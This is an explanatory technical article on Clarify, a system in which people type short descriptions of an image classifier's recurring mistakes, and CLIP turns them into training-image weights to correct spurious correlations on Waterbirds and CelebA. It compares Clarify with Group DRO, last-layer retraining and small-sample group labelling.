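# Correcting image classifiers with human-written descriptions of their failures

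## Why correct a classifier by describing its mistakes?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as kinds of bird or types of tumour. Developers build one by showing a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting the network until its answers match the labels. The classifier can be right on almost every picture and still fail on one recognisable kind, such as waterbirds photographed in a forest. To repair such a failure, a person can look through the classifier's mistakes and type a short phrase describing what they share. A second model, which matches pictures to text, uses the phrase to change how much each training picture counts, and the developers retrain the classifier. Lee, Lam and colleagues built the main system of this kind at Stanford University and describe it in *Clarify* (2024).

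### How standard training picks up a shortcut

Standard training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over all N training examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its correct class, $f(x_i;\theta)$ the network's answer, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. The formula doesn't depend on why an answer is right, so if an incidental feature of the pictures correlates with the class, the network can lower its average loss by using it. Such a link, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious correlation.

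Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted the diagnosis even though they showed nothing about the lungs. Networks are prone to this because they tend to learn whatever is easiest. When several features predict the class equally well, a network usually relies on the simplest one, according to earlier studies reviewed by Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*.

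Most experiments on the problem use two datasets in which the shortcut is known. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They classed seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, puffins and mallards) as waterbirds and every other species as landbirds. They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The second dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity photographs, and its shortcut was already present in them. The task is to tell whether a person is blond, and the incidental feature is gender. Of the 24,267 blond people in the training set, 1,387 are men.

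A group is the set of images that share both a class and an incidental feature, which gives four groups in each dataset. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
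| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The arithmetic makes the temptation plain. A classifier that ignored the bird and answered from the background alone would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 95%. It would also be wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird in a forest. Average accuracy hides this, so researchers report worst-group accuracy as well, which *HSFM* (2026) and most other work in the field define over the four groups. It is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

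$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\, \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

Networks can learn to classify the rare groups in their training data and still do poorly on new images from those groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, until it correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. Delzer and Bender explain such gaps by arguing that a large network can memorise 56 unusual images and keep using the background to classify everything else.

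The numbers vary widely with the network and training settings. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), standard training reaches 74.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, but 33.4% when the training set excludes the 240 images in the two rare groups. Across the experiments in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), standard training's worst-group accuracy ranges from 20% to 84%. A single baseline figure therefore means little unless the methods being compared use the same network and training recipe.

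Results on these two datasets may not carry over to others. Bell and colleagues compared 22 correction methods on a range of benchmarks and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. They also judged the benchmarks by three criteria: standard training should fail on some group, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly. Waterbirds and CelebA did well on these criteria. By their measure, spurious correlation is not the main source of difficulty on NICO++. The two datasets therefore seem to be fair tests of correction methods when one strong shortcut dominates, but a poor guide to classifiers that fail for other reasons.

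### Remedies that need group labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, changes what training minimises. Where standard training lowers the average loss over all images, Group DRO lowers the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{g}\, L_g(\theta)$$

with $L_g(\theta)$ the average loss over group g. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss, so that they count for more in the next update. There is a catch. Once a network has memorised every training image, every group's loss is close to zero and no worst group remains to improve. With ordinary settings Group DRO did no better than standard training on CelebA, at 41.1% for both. It reached 86.7% only when Sagawa and colleagues added a penalty strong enough to stop the network from memorising.

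Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) replaces only the last layer of a trained network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested networks that had been trained on Waterbirds in the standard way. Replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. The networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, and the fault lay largely in how the last layer weighed bird against background. DFR fits a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. The smallest group limits the size of this set. The Waterbirds validation data contain 133 waterbirds on land, which allows 532 images in all. Fitting one layer takes minutes, and in their experiments DFR and Group DRO both reached roughly 90% on the worst groups of the two datasets.

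Both methods need group labels, which record the incidental feature for each image. Group DRO needs them for the whole training set and DFR for a smaller set. Some other methods try to guess the groups. Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong, using those images as stand-ins for the rare groups. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods in this literature, including those that train without group labels, still use group-labelled images to choose their settings.

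### What labels cost, and what they cannot supply

Most datasets have no group labels, and the usual complaint is that adding them is expensive. Lee and colleagues argue that existing remedies need extra annotation on a scale comparable to the original training data, so a project that has already spent its budget on class labels can't afford them.

This argument is now weaker for everyday photographs. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) compared published prices for human labelling with the cost of running LLaVA-NeXT, a freely available model that answers questions about images. For 40,000 yes-or-no labels on CelebA pictures, human annotators would cost $530 to $2,420 and the model about $4. At those rates, labelling one feature in all 162,770 CelebA training images would cost roughly $2,200 to $9,800 by hand and under $20 with the model. The quality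 of the model's labels depends on the feature. They matched CelebA's original labels on 986 of 1,000 images for "male" but on only 226 for "pale skin". Gender is the feature that matters for the blond-hair task, so the model's labels would be good enough for it.

The harder problem is knowing which incidental features to label, because somebody has to think of a feature before a person or a model can label it, and there are a huge number of candidates. Someone assembling a pneumonia dataset, for example, would have had little reason to record which hospital's metal token appeared in each scan. Delzer and Bender tried to find the feature automatically with a program that groups images by which pixels influenced the classifier's answer. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small, and rare groups are where help is most needed.

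A rough guess at the feature causing the mistakes can still improve a classifier. Sagawa and colleagues ran Group DRO on CelebA without the gender labels, using instead whether the person wore lipstick, plus four attributes chosen as distractors. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty. But lipstick is a close proxy for gender, and the experimenters already knew that gender was the problem.

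### Annotating after training

A typed phrase can replace thousands of group labels only if a person notices the feature and a program can find it in the images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI developed such a program, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space shared by both networks. Radford and colleagues trained the networks on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. At each step they took a batch of 32,768 matching pairs and adjusted both networks to turn each image's arrow toward the arrow for its own text and away from the arrows for the other texts in the batch.

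After this training, the arrow for the word "forest" points in much the same direction as the arrows for pictures of forests. The cosine of the angle between a phrase's arrow and a picture's arrow, called the image-text similarity, measures how well the phrase fits the picture. For features that CLIP recognises, a phrase is therefore enough to give every image in a dataset a rough group label, without anyone collecting examples, training a detector or labelling images one by one.

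People still have to notice the spurious feature, but Clarify makes this easier by showing them the classifier's mistakes first. Group labels record a feature that somebody suspected in advance, regardless of what the classifier later does. Lee and colleagues instead collect annotations after a first round of training, when even an annotator who has never heard of spurious correlations can see that most of the misclassified waterbirds are standing among trees. Each annotation also describes a concept rather than a single image, so typing "forest" once provides information about every waterbird in the training set.

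The annotator describes something the classifier should ignore, which Lee and colleagues call negative knowledge. They give two reasons for preferring this to a list of features the classifier should use. First, much of what people know about recognising a bird is tacit, so they find it easier to point to an error than to write down a rule. Second, a classifier that already works well has only a few consistent failures, while a full list of useful features would be long. Both reasons seem plausible, but the experiments do not compare negative knowledge with asking people for the right features.

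The wider approach comes from interactive machine learning, which dates back at least to 2003 and in which users steer a model by labelling a few examples, seeing the effect and labelling more. Later researchers treated users as teachers who could convey whole concepts, usually through selected examples or a fixed menu of features. Clarify instead accepts free text, such as "water background", and works on existing classifiers that weren't designed around concepts. The team first presented it in *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, a 2023 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The full paper followed in 2024 at the ACM Symposium on User Interface Software and Technology. To the team's knowledge, Clarify was the first system to let non-experts use natural language to improve a model, from spotting the error to retraining.

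## How does a typed phrase become weights on training images?

In Clarify, the annotator types the phrase on a web page. A retraining procedure then searches the training images, which the annotator never sees, for what the phrase describes and changes each image's weight.

### Writing and revising the phrase

Lee and colleagues explain the page with a toy classifier that should tell squares from ovals but has learned to use colour instead. The annotator sees one class at a time, here the squares, in images from a validation set that the developers held back from training. Squares that the classifier labelled correctly appear on the left, and squares that it labelled as ovals appear on the right. Because every image shows a square, the annotator only has to compare the two groups. The squares on the left are blue and the ones on the right are red.

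The annotator types "red" into a text box to complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." The sentence avoids terms such as "feature" and "model failure", which people outside the field may not know.

The program then takes the CLIP embeddings of the phrase T and each validation image I, $e_T$ and $e_I$, and computes their cosine:

$$\text{sim}(I,T) = \frac{e_I \cdot e_T}{\lVert e_I \rVert \, \lVert e_T \rVert}$$

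An image counts as containing red if this image-text similarity is above a threshold. The page then moves the matching images in the class to the right and the rest to the left, and shows a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates the errors from the correct predictions.

The redrawn page helps the annotator tell apart two ways a phrase can fail, which the score alone would not do. CLIP may not find the feature the annotator had in mind, in which case some red squares appear on the non-matching side and the annotator can try "red square" or "crimson". Or CLIP may find the feature, but the feature doesn't explain the errors. The split then looks right but the score stays low, and the annotator has to go back to the first view and think of another feature, such as the size or orientation of the squares.

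The page also lists earlier attempts with their scores. One participant in the user study wanted it to highlight the latest attempt because they repeatedly had to search for it. Another wasn't sure how many criteria a phrase could contain, and found that combining them, as in "dark backgrounds and a lot of trees", was sometimes necessary for a good score. CLIP accepts combined phrases but turns each one into a single embedding, so each image still gets one similarity and the class is still split only once.

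### The Error Score and the threshold

The number on the page is the Error Score. It treats the phrase as a test for mistakes: if an image matches, predict that the classifier got it wrong. Two rates describe such a test. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of misclassified images that match, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of correctly classified images that match. Class-balanced accuracy gives the two sets equal say, however many images each contains:

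$$\text{Acc}_\tau = \frac{\text{TPR}(\tau) + (1 - \text{FPR}(\tau))}{2}$$

Here τ is the similarity threshold. Lee and colleagues take the best value of this accuracy over all thresholds, subtract 0.5 and double the result. Substituting the formula above shows that the Error Score is the largest gap between the two rates:

$$\text{Error Score} = 2\left(\max_\tau \text{Acc}_\tau - 0.5\right) = \max_\tau \left[\text{TPR}(\tau) - \text{FPR}(\tau)\right]$$

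A phrase that matches every error and no correct image scores 1. A phrase that matches both at the same rate scores 0.

Suppose the validation set contains 100 squares, and the classifier got 20 wrong and 80 right. The table shows what "red" might match at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Errors matched | Correct images matched | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
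| Middle | 15 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 |
| Strict | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 0.40 − 0.025 = 0.375 |

If these were the only options, the Error Score would be 0.55. The class-balanced accuracy at the middle threshold is 77.5%, and 2 × (0.775 − 0.5) is also 0.55. Ordinary accuracy would be a poor guide here because the middle threshold predicts 79 of the 100 outcomes correctly, while a phrase that matched nothing would predict 80 correctly.

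Clarify can set τ automatically to the value that maximises the Error Score, or the annotator can choose it after looking at the similarities of some sample images. The automatic search picks whichever threshold happens to work best on the images at hand, so even a meaningless phrase will usually score a little above 0.

The score affects training indirectly, although Lee and colleagues stress that it is a rough guide for the annotator and plays no part in training. It isn't in the training objective, but if an annotator enters several phrases for a class, Clarify retrains with only the highest-scoring one. The score also determines the threshold when that is set automatically. A phrase that scores highest by chance is therefore used to set the training weights.

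### From one phrase to two slices

The annotator produces a record (c, T, τ), which Lee and colleagues call an error annotation, where c is the class, T is the text and τ is the similarity threshold. For the bird classifier, c might be "waterbird", T might be "forest" and τ would be the cosine similarity above which an image counts as a forest scene.

The program computes the similarity between "forest" and every waterbird in the training set, then splits the class in two:

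$$D_{>} = \{(x_i, y_i) : y_i = c,\ \text{sim}(x_i, T) > \tau\}$$

$$D_{\leq} = \{(x_i, y_i) : y_i = c,\ \text{sim}(x_i, T) \leq \tau\}$$

These two subsets are the slices. Ideally, the first contains the waterbirds in forests and the second the waterbirds on water. The classifier should do well on both without relying on the feature that separates them. Lee and colleagues tried two ways to achieve this.

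Slice-balanced weighting splits a class's total weight equally between the slice that matches the phrase and the slice that doesn't. If m of the class's n images match, each matching image can get a weight of n/(2m) and each of the others a weight of n/(2(n − m)). The weights add up to n, so the class as a whole counts for as much as before. They stay fixed throughout training.

Worst-slice training sets no weights in advance. It minimises the larger of the two average losses:

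$$\max\left(L(f_\theta, D_{>}),\ L(f_\theta, D_{\leq})\right)$$

Networks learn from small random batches of images. For each batch, the program compares the average loss on matching and non-matching images, then updates the classifier using only the slice with the higher loss. Early in training this will usually be the forest slice. Once the classifier does as well on forests as on water, the updates start to alternate between the two slices. Group DRO has the same goal but adjusts its group weights gradually, whereas worst-slice training switches completely from one batch to the next. This probably makes training erratic when a slice is small, since its average loss may come from only a few images.

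Both schemes treat the two slices symmetrically. An annotator who typed "lake" instead of "forest" would produce much the same split with the sides swapped, and retraining would give about the same result.

The objective above covers only the annotated class, and a classifier trained only on waterbirds could bring it to zero by always predicting "waterbird". Training must therefore also include images of the other classes, but Lee and colleagues don't specify how they combine the terms. They also report a single Clarify figure for each setting, without separating the two schemes, so it is hard to know which works better.

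### A worked example

For example, a class might have 1,000 training images, 50 of which belong to a minority group, such as waterbirds in forests. Standard training gives every image a weight of 1, so the minority carries 5% of the total weight. If the phrase matches 60 images, 40 of them from the minority, it misses 10 minority images and wrongly includes 20 others.

Under slice-balanced weighting, the 60 matching images share a weight of 500, or 8.33 each. The other 940 share the remaining 500, or 0.53 each. Each matched image therefore counts about 15.7 times as much as an unmatched one. The minority's share of the total weight is

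$$\frac{40 \times 8.33 + 10 \times 0.53}{1000} \approx 34\%$$

With perfect labels, the minority would get 50% of the total weight. Most of the shortfall comes from the 20 wrongly matched images, which take a third of the weight meant for the minority. The 10 minority images that the phrase missed each have a weight of 0.53, down from 1 without the phrase.

In general, if a is the fraction of matched images that truly belong to the minority, and b is the same fraction among unmatched images, the minority's share of the weight is (a + b)/2. When the minority is rare, b is close to zero, so the share is roughly a/2 and depends mostly on how pure the matched slice is. The next table applies this rule to other phrases for the same class.

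| Phrase | Images matched | Truly minority | Weight of a matched image relative to an unmatched one | Minority's share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 50 | 19.0 | 50% |
| As in the example | 60 | 40 | 15.7 | 34% |
| Too narrow | 20 | 20 | 49.0 | 52% |
| Too broad | 200 | 50 | 4.0 | 12.5% |
| Unrelated | 200 | 10 | 4.0 | 5% |

The phrase that is too broad matches every minority image but has little effect. The narrow phrase looks excellent by this measure, but it puts half the class's weight on 20 images and leaves the other 30 minority images with less weight than before. If those 20 are unusual in some other way, the classifier may learn that difference too.

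Matching errors also weaken worst-slice training, because the wrongly matched images are mostly easy ones that lower their slice's average loss. If both slices reach an average loss of 0.3, and the 20 easy images in the matched slice average 0.1, then the 40 true minority images in that slice must average 0.4. The objective treats the two slices as equal even though the minority images still have a higher loss.

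### How much do matching errors matter in practice?

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied the same dilution with ordinary group labels. They flipped a random fraction of the labels for the incidental feature and retrained the last layer of a network, weighting each group by the inverse of its apparent size. When the minority is rare, even a small error rate dilutes it substantially. In the class of 1,000, flipping 5% of the labels removes two or three images from the minority of 50 but adds about 48 from the majority. Half of the images labeled as minority are then mislabeled, and the true minority's share of the weight falls from 50% to 25%.

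Their CelebA results show how this affects accuracy. The images available for retraining included about 16 blond women for every blond man. The second column below follows from that ratio and the rule above, and the third gives the worst-group accuracy they measured.

| Gender labels flipped | Blond men's share of the blond class's weight | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 86.1% |
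| 5% | 27% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 19% | 82.4% |
| 15% | 14% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 11% | 78.7% |
| No gender labels, classes weighted equally | 6% | 73.9% |

Raising the men's share from 6% to 27% gained almost 9 points, and raising it further to 50% gained fewer than 4 more. This suggests that a phrase that raises the minority's share to 34% instead of 50% would still give most of the benefit. Group weighting accounts for only part of the improvement on CelebA. Retraining with no weighting gave 44.3%, so giving the two classes equal weight contributed about 30 points.

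On Waterbirds, flipping labels barely changed worst-group accuracy, which stayed near 91%. This is weak evidence of how robust the method is, because Stromberg and colleagues retrained on validation images, in which each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and water, so there was no imbalance for the labels to correct. Clarify reweights the original training set, where the imbalance is 95 to 5.

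They also proved that, in a simplified model, as the fraction of flipped labels rises from zero to one half, the corrected classifier's worst-group accuracy falls smoothly to the level of standard training, but no lower. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the groups are symmetric around their averages and equally spread out. More importantly for Clarify, it assumes that the errors are random.

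CLIP makes more errors on some groups of images than on others. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, used CLIP to label the backgrounds in Waterbirds and checked its labels against the true ones. It was right for 98.3% of waterbirds on water but only 83.9% of waterbirds on land, the rarest group. They attribute the lower figure to ambiguous pictures that a simple phrase doesn't capture. Some backgrounds in the dataset contain both land and water.

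The worked example can be repeated for real images using Ghosal and Li's percentages. Of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, CLIP would place about 47 correctly. It would also put about 18 of the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water into the land slice. Slice-balanced weighting would then raise the share of the class's weight held by waterbirds on land from 5% to about 37%. The share held by the 184 images of landbirds on water would rise from 5% to about 32% of their class's weight. Both results are close to the 34% in the invented example. The comparison isn't exact, because Ghosal and Li gave CLIP one phrase for land and one for water and took the better match, whereas Clarify uses a single phrase and a cut-off.

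The images that CLIP misplaces lose about half their weight, and they are likely to be atypical, such as a duck on a muddy bank with water behind it. This matters if the classifier also does poorly on these images, because the correction is then weakest where it is most needed.

### Is the best-scoring threshold the best one for training?

The automatic threshold can make dilution worse because the Error Score compares rates, while the purity of a slice depends on counts, which can be very different in the training set.

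If minority images match "red" at the same rate as the errors did, and majority images at the same rate as the correct predictions, then in the class of 1,000 with a minority of 50, the middle of the three thresholds picks up about 38 minority images and 190 others. The minority's share of the weight rises from 5% to only 9%. The strict threshold picks up 20 minority images and 24 others, raising the share to 24%. The middle threshold therefore produces a much weaker correction than the strict one, even though its Error Score is clearly better (0.55 against 0.375).

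This problem shrinks as phrases get better at separating the minority from the majority. The phrase in the worked example matches 80% of the minority and 2% of the majority, a gap of 0.78, and CLIP separates the Waterbirds backgrounds about that well. The problem should be worst for phrases that separate the groups only moderately well, especially when the validation set is balanced and the training set is not. A 20% rate of false matches looks tolerable on a balanced validation set, but in training those matches would outnumber a minority that makes up 5% of the images. Choosing τ by hand could avoid this, though an annotator who sees only validation images can't know how rare the feature is in training. Lee and colleagues don't compare rules for setting the threshold.

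Another option is to drop the hard cut-off. Ghosal and Li let each image belong partly to several groups. They turn the two similarities into a probability, with a constant κ that controls how sharply it moves between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{land} \mid I) = \frac{e^{\text{sim}(I,\,\text{land})/\kappa}}{e^{\text{sim}(I,\,\text{land})/\kappa} + e^{\text{sim}(I,\,\text{water})/\kappa}}$$

An image of a bird on a shoreline might be labelled 60% land and 40% water, and its loss then counts toward both groups in those proportions. With CLIP supplying the labels, splitting images this way rather than assigning each to one group raised worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 89.4% on Waterbirds and from 87.8% to 88.8% on CelebA. The CelebA gain is about the size of the variation between training runs. Clarify could not use the formula directly, because the formula needs a phrase for each alternative and the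 annotator writes only one. But the results suggest that the cut-off lowers worst-group accuracy by at most a point or two when CLIP recognises the feature well.

### Why not just give the mistakes more weight?

A developer could skip the phrase and raise the weight of misclassified images directly, as Just Train Twice does. Stromberg and colleagues tested a variant that takes the mistakes from a classifier restricted to a few features, which therefore tends to rely on the shortcut. The variant then retrains only the last layer of the main network, and it needs no annotator. Worst-group accuracy was 83.5% on CelebA and 92.5% on Waterbirds. The CelebA figure is higher than that of group weighting with 5% of the labels flipped.

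Like nearly all such methods, it still needs some group labels to choose its settings, including how much extra weight to give. Clarify's retraining step adds no such settings to the original training. Developers can also read a phrase and reject it. If the misclassified images are mostly mislabelled or damaged, automatic reweighting will amplify them, whereas an annotator may notice the problem. Still, given these results, a method that takes a person's time has to perform fairly well to be worth using.

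### Limits built into the design

Lee and colleagues say their approach would work with any form of training, but in their experiments they train only the last layer, on top of an unchanged CLIP image network. Reweighting can therefore change how the last layer combines the network's features, but it can't create new ones. This restriction is mild on Waterbirds, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that even a network trained in the standard way had learned to recognise the birds. It would be serious if the unchanged network had no good way to tell the classes apart without the shortcut.

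One version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, measures the similarity between images and phrases, and in some of the experiments it also supplies the classifier's features. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Clarify inherits CLIP's weaknesses, including its limited coverage of medical and scientific images. An image network might well detect a hospital's metal marker on an X-ray, allowing a classifier to exploit it, even if no phrase a person would type lies close to the marker in CLIP's shared space. The annotator could then notice the problem and describe it correctly but still be unable to fix it.

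Clarify keeps one phrase per class, so it can't address two shortcuts in the same class. Suppose a classifier fails on waterbirds in forests and in blurred photographs. Separating both features would take four slices, but an error annotation produces only two. If "forest" has the higher Error Score, the blurred photographs stay scattered across both slices and gain weight only by chance. Typing "forest or blurred" doesn't solve this, because CLIP compresses the phrase into one embedding. A developer could retrain and then collect a second round of phrases, but would need a way to combine the new weights with the old ones. The experiments cover only one round.

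Another limit is that a shortcut can remain useful when only one class is annotated. In the user study, each participant described only the class with the highest error rate in each dataset. The Waterbirds classifier discussed earlier, which answers from the background alone, is right 95% of the time. With equal weight on the two classes, perfect slice-balanced weighting of the waterbirds would reduce its accuracy to 72.5%, because the background rule would be wrong for half the waterbirds by weight but still right for 95% of landbirds. The background would remain a useful clue unless the landbirds were balanced too, which would reduce the accuracy to 50%. Worst-slice training can discourage the shortcut more strongly, but landbirds on water have no slice of their own, so nothing in the objective keeps the classifier from failing on them.

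### What code is available?

Lee and colleagues have published a repository that its documentation describes as the code for the non-expert user interface. It contains the web page, written with the Python framework Flask, and a script that downloads the features the page needs. The program saves a log of each session. The instructions cover running the page on one computer or serving it to many users at once, but not retraining. A team that wants to repeat the whole process can collect phrases with the original page but should expect to write the training step from the paper. Training a single layer is not much work, but it is harder to settle the choices that the paper leaves open, above all how to combine the annotated class and the other classes in the loss.

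## How much work does the annotator do?

In Clarify's user study, annotators spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset, far less than the hours it would take to label a training set by hand. But some methods need only a small labelled sample, and the 2.7 minutes exclude much of the work before and after the session.

### The user study

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants had to live in the United States, speak English as their primary language and have some programming experience. They also needed more than 50 earlier submissions on the site and an approval rate of at least 95%. They didn't have to know anything about machine learning, but their programming experience probably made them more at ease with software than most people who do paid online tasks.

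After a short tutorial, each participant worked on a Waterbirds classifier and a CelebA classifier. They saw only the class with the highest error rate in each dataset, so they didn't have to choose which class to examine. The standard deviation of their times was 2.5 minutes, almost as large as the mean. Since times can't be negative, this suggests that many people finished quickly and a few took much longer. The published phrases averaged roughly three or four per person for each dataset, or less than a minute per phrase, including the time spent looking at pictures.

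The participants' comments suggest that the task was easier to understand than to do. Two people found the study a little confusing, one of them only at first. Another understood that the aim was to find the AI's weakness, "but finding that weakness was hard". Others wrote that the real datasets were harder than the tutorial's example, or that it was difficult to think of different phrases. Those who described a strategy mostly followed the one the page encourages, which was to look for something the misclassified pictures had in common and type a guess as a starting point. Lee and colleagues add that some participants noticed only very conspicuous features or wrote phrases too general to help, probably because they didn't know what the classifier could do.

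### What else could the annotator do in 2.7 minutes?

For comparison, Lee and colleagues cite a study in which people needed 4.4 minutes to produce high-quality labels for 100 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 10.2 minutes for 100 images from K-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), both simpler datasets. The figures come from *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling* (2022), in which Chang, Yang and Igarashi asked 24 people in Japan to sort images into ten classes, with half the people working as quickly as possible and the other half as carefully as possible.

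| Dataset | Quick: time for 100 images | Quick: labels correct | Careful: time for 100 images | Careful: labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 min 23 s | 97.6% | 4 min 42 s | 97.6% |
| K-MNIST | 5 min 37 s | 58.1% | 10 min 13 s | 60.1% |

The 4.4 minutes matches the quick group's time on MNIST, and the 10.2 minutes matches the careful group's time on K-MNIST. "High-quality" is a poor description of the K-MNIST labels, since 40% were wrong. The quick group did almost as well in little more than half the time, so the 10.2 minutes mostly reflects how hard the characters were to read. MNIST is the better comparison. At 4.4 minutes per 100 images, an annotator could label about 61 images in 2.7 minutes.

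A group label should take less time than a digit label, because the annotator chooses between two answers instead of ten. *A Taught-Observe-Ask (TOA) Method for Object Detection with Critical Supervision* (2017) gives 1.6 seconds as the time to answer a simple yes-or-no question about an image, or about 100 answers in 2.7 minutes. In *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020), people labelling sports photographs took 4.1 seconds per image, or about 40 images in the same time. An annotator could therefore supply roughly 40 to 100 group labels in the 2.7 minutes it takes to use Clarify.

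### How many group labels does a repair need?

Group DRO normally needs group labels for the whole training set, but Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, got similar results with a small fraction of them. They train a network on the labelled images to predict the incidental feature, such as the background. Group DRO then uses the network's predictions in place of real labels for the rest of the training set.

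The main difficulty is that a predictor trained on unbalanced data tends to assign rare cases to the majority. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each of the four groups, so that the predictor learns from a similar number of guessed labels in each. With 993 labelled CelebA images, only 8 of which showed blond men, this raised the predictor's accuracy on blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%.

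The next table gives the worst-group accuracy Nam and colleagues measured and the labelling time implied by the two speeds above. The rows for all images show ordinary Group DRO.

| Images with group labels | Number | Time at 1.6 s each | Time at 4.1 s each | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 5% of validation set | 60 | 1.6 min | 4.1 min | 87.1% |
| Waterbirds, 10% of validation set | 120 | 3.2 min | 8.2 min | 88.9% |
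| Waterbirds, all training and validation images | 5,994 | 2.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 89.2% |
| CelebA, 5% of validation set | 993 | 26 min | 68 min | 86.7% |
| CelebA, 10% of validation set | 1,987 | 53 min | 2.3 hours | 90.0% |
| CelebA, all training and validation images | 182,637 | 81 hours | 208 hours | 88.5% |

On Waterbirds, labelling a small sample takes about as long as a Clarify session and almost matches the accuracy of full labelling. On CelebA it takes roughly 10 to 25 times as long as a session, but the smaller sample still takes about an hour at most. The accuracies aren't directly comparable with Clarify's, because Nam and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50 and Lee and colleagues trained one layer on top of CLIP. Labelling only a small sample also takes more computing, because the method needs an extra network and several rounds of guessing.

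*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) reports a variant that applies Group DRO only to the last layer. It remained competitive with full Group DRO with only a fraction of the group labels.

However, the validation set makes the Waterbirds result look better, because half of its waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in the training set. A random sample of 60 validation images contains six or seven waterbirds on land, while 60 training images would probably contain one or none. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) show the effect of this difference in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, where they retrained the last layer with no group labels and gave the two classes equal weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.6% when they used validation images and 77.4% when they used held-back training images.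 On CelebA, whose validation set has the same imbalance as its training set, the two figures were 73.7% and 73.0%.

A team could make up for the imbalance by choosing which images to label. It already knows each image's class, so in CelebA it could label only the images of blond people, 6% of whom are men. About 134 of these images would contain 8 blond men, and labelling them would take under 4 minutes at the faster speed. Nam and colleagues sampled from all four groups and didn't test this.

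LaBonte and colleagues also tried requesting class labels, but not group labels, for a few images. They compared a fully trained network with a copy saved early in training and requested labels for the images on which the two disagreed most. They needed labels for less than 3% of the held-out images, in some cases only 20, and reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. But they still used group-labelled images to choose the settings.

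A more recent method, *ProME* (2026), infers the groups in the training set but still fits the last layer on validation images with group labels. The group labels that Delzer and Bender obtained automatically usually gave a weaker correction than true labels. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how long people take to write descriptions with how long they take to label a small sample for the same classifier.

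The best argument for Clarify is that its 2.7 minutes include finding the spurious feature, while the times in the table start only after somebody has decided to label backgrounds or gender. Once the feature is known, a team could get the group labels from CLIP, a question-answering model or a small hand-labelled sample, depending on which recognises the feature best.

### Judging examples instead of writing phrases

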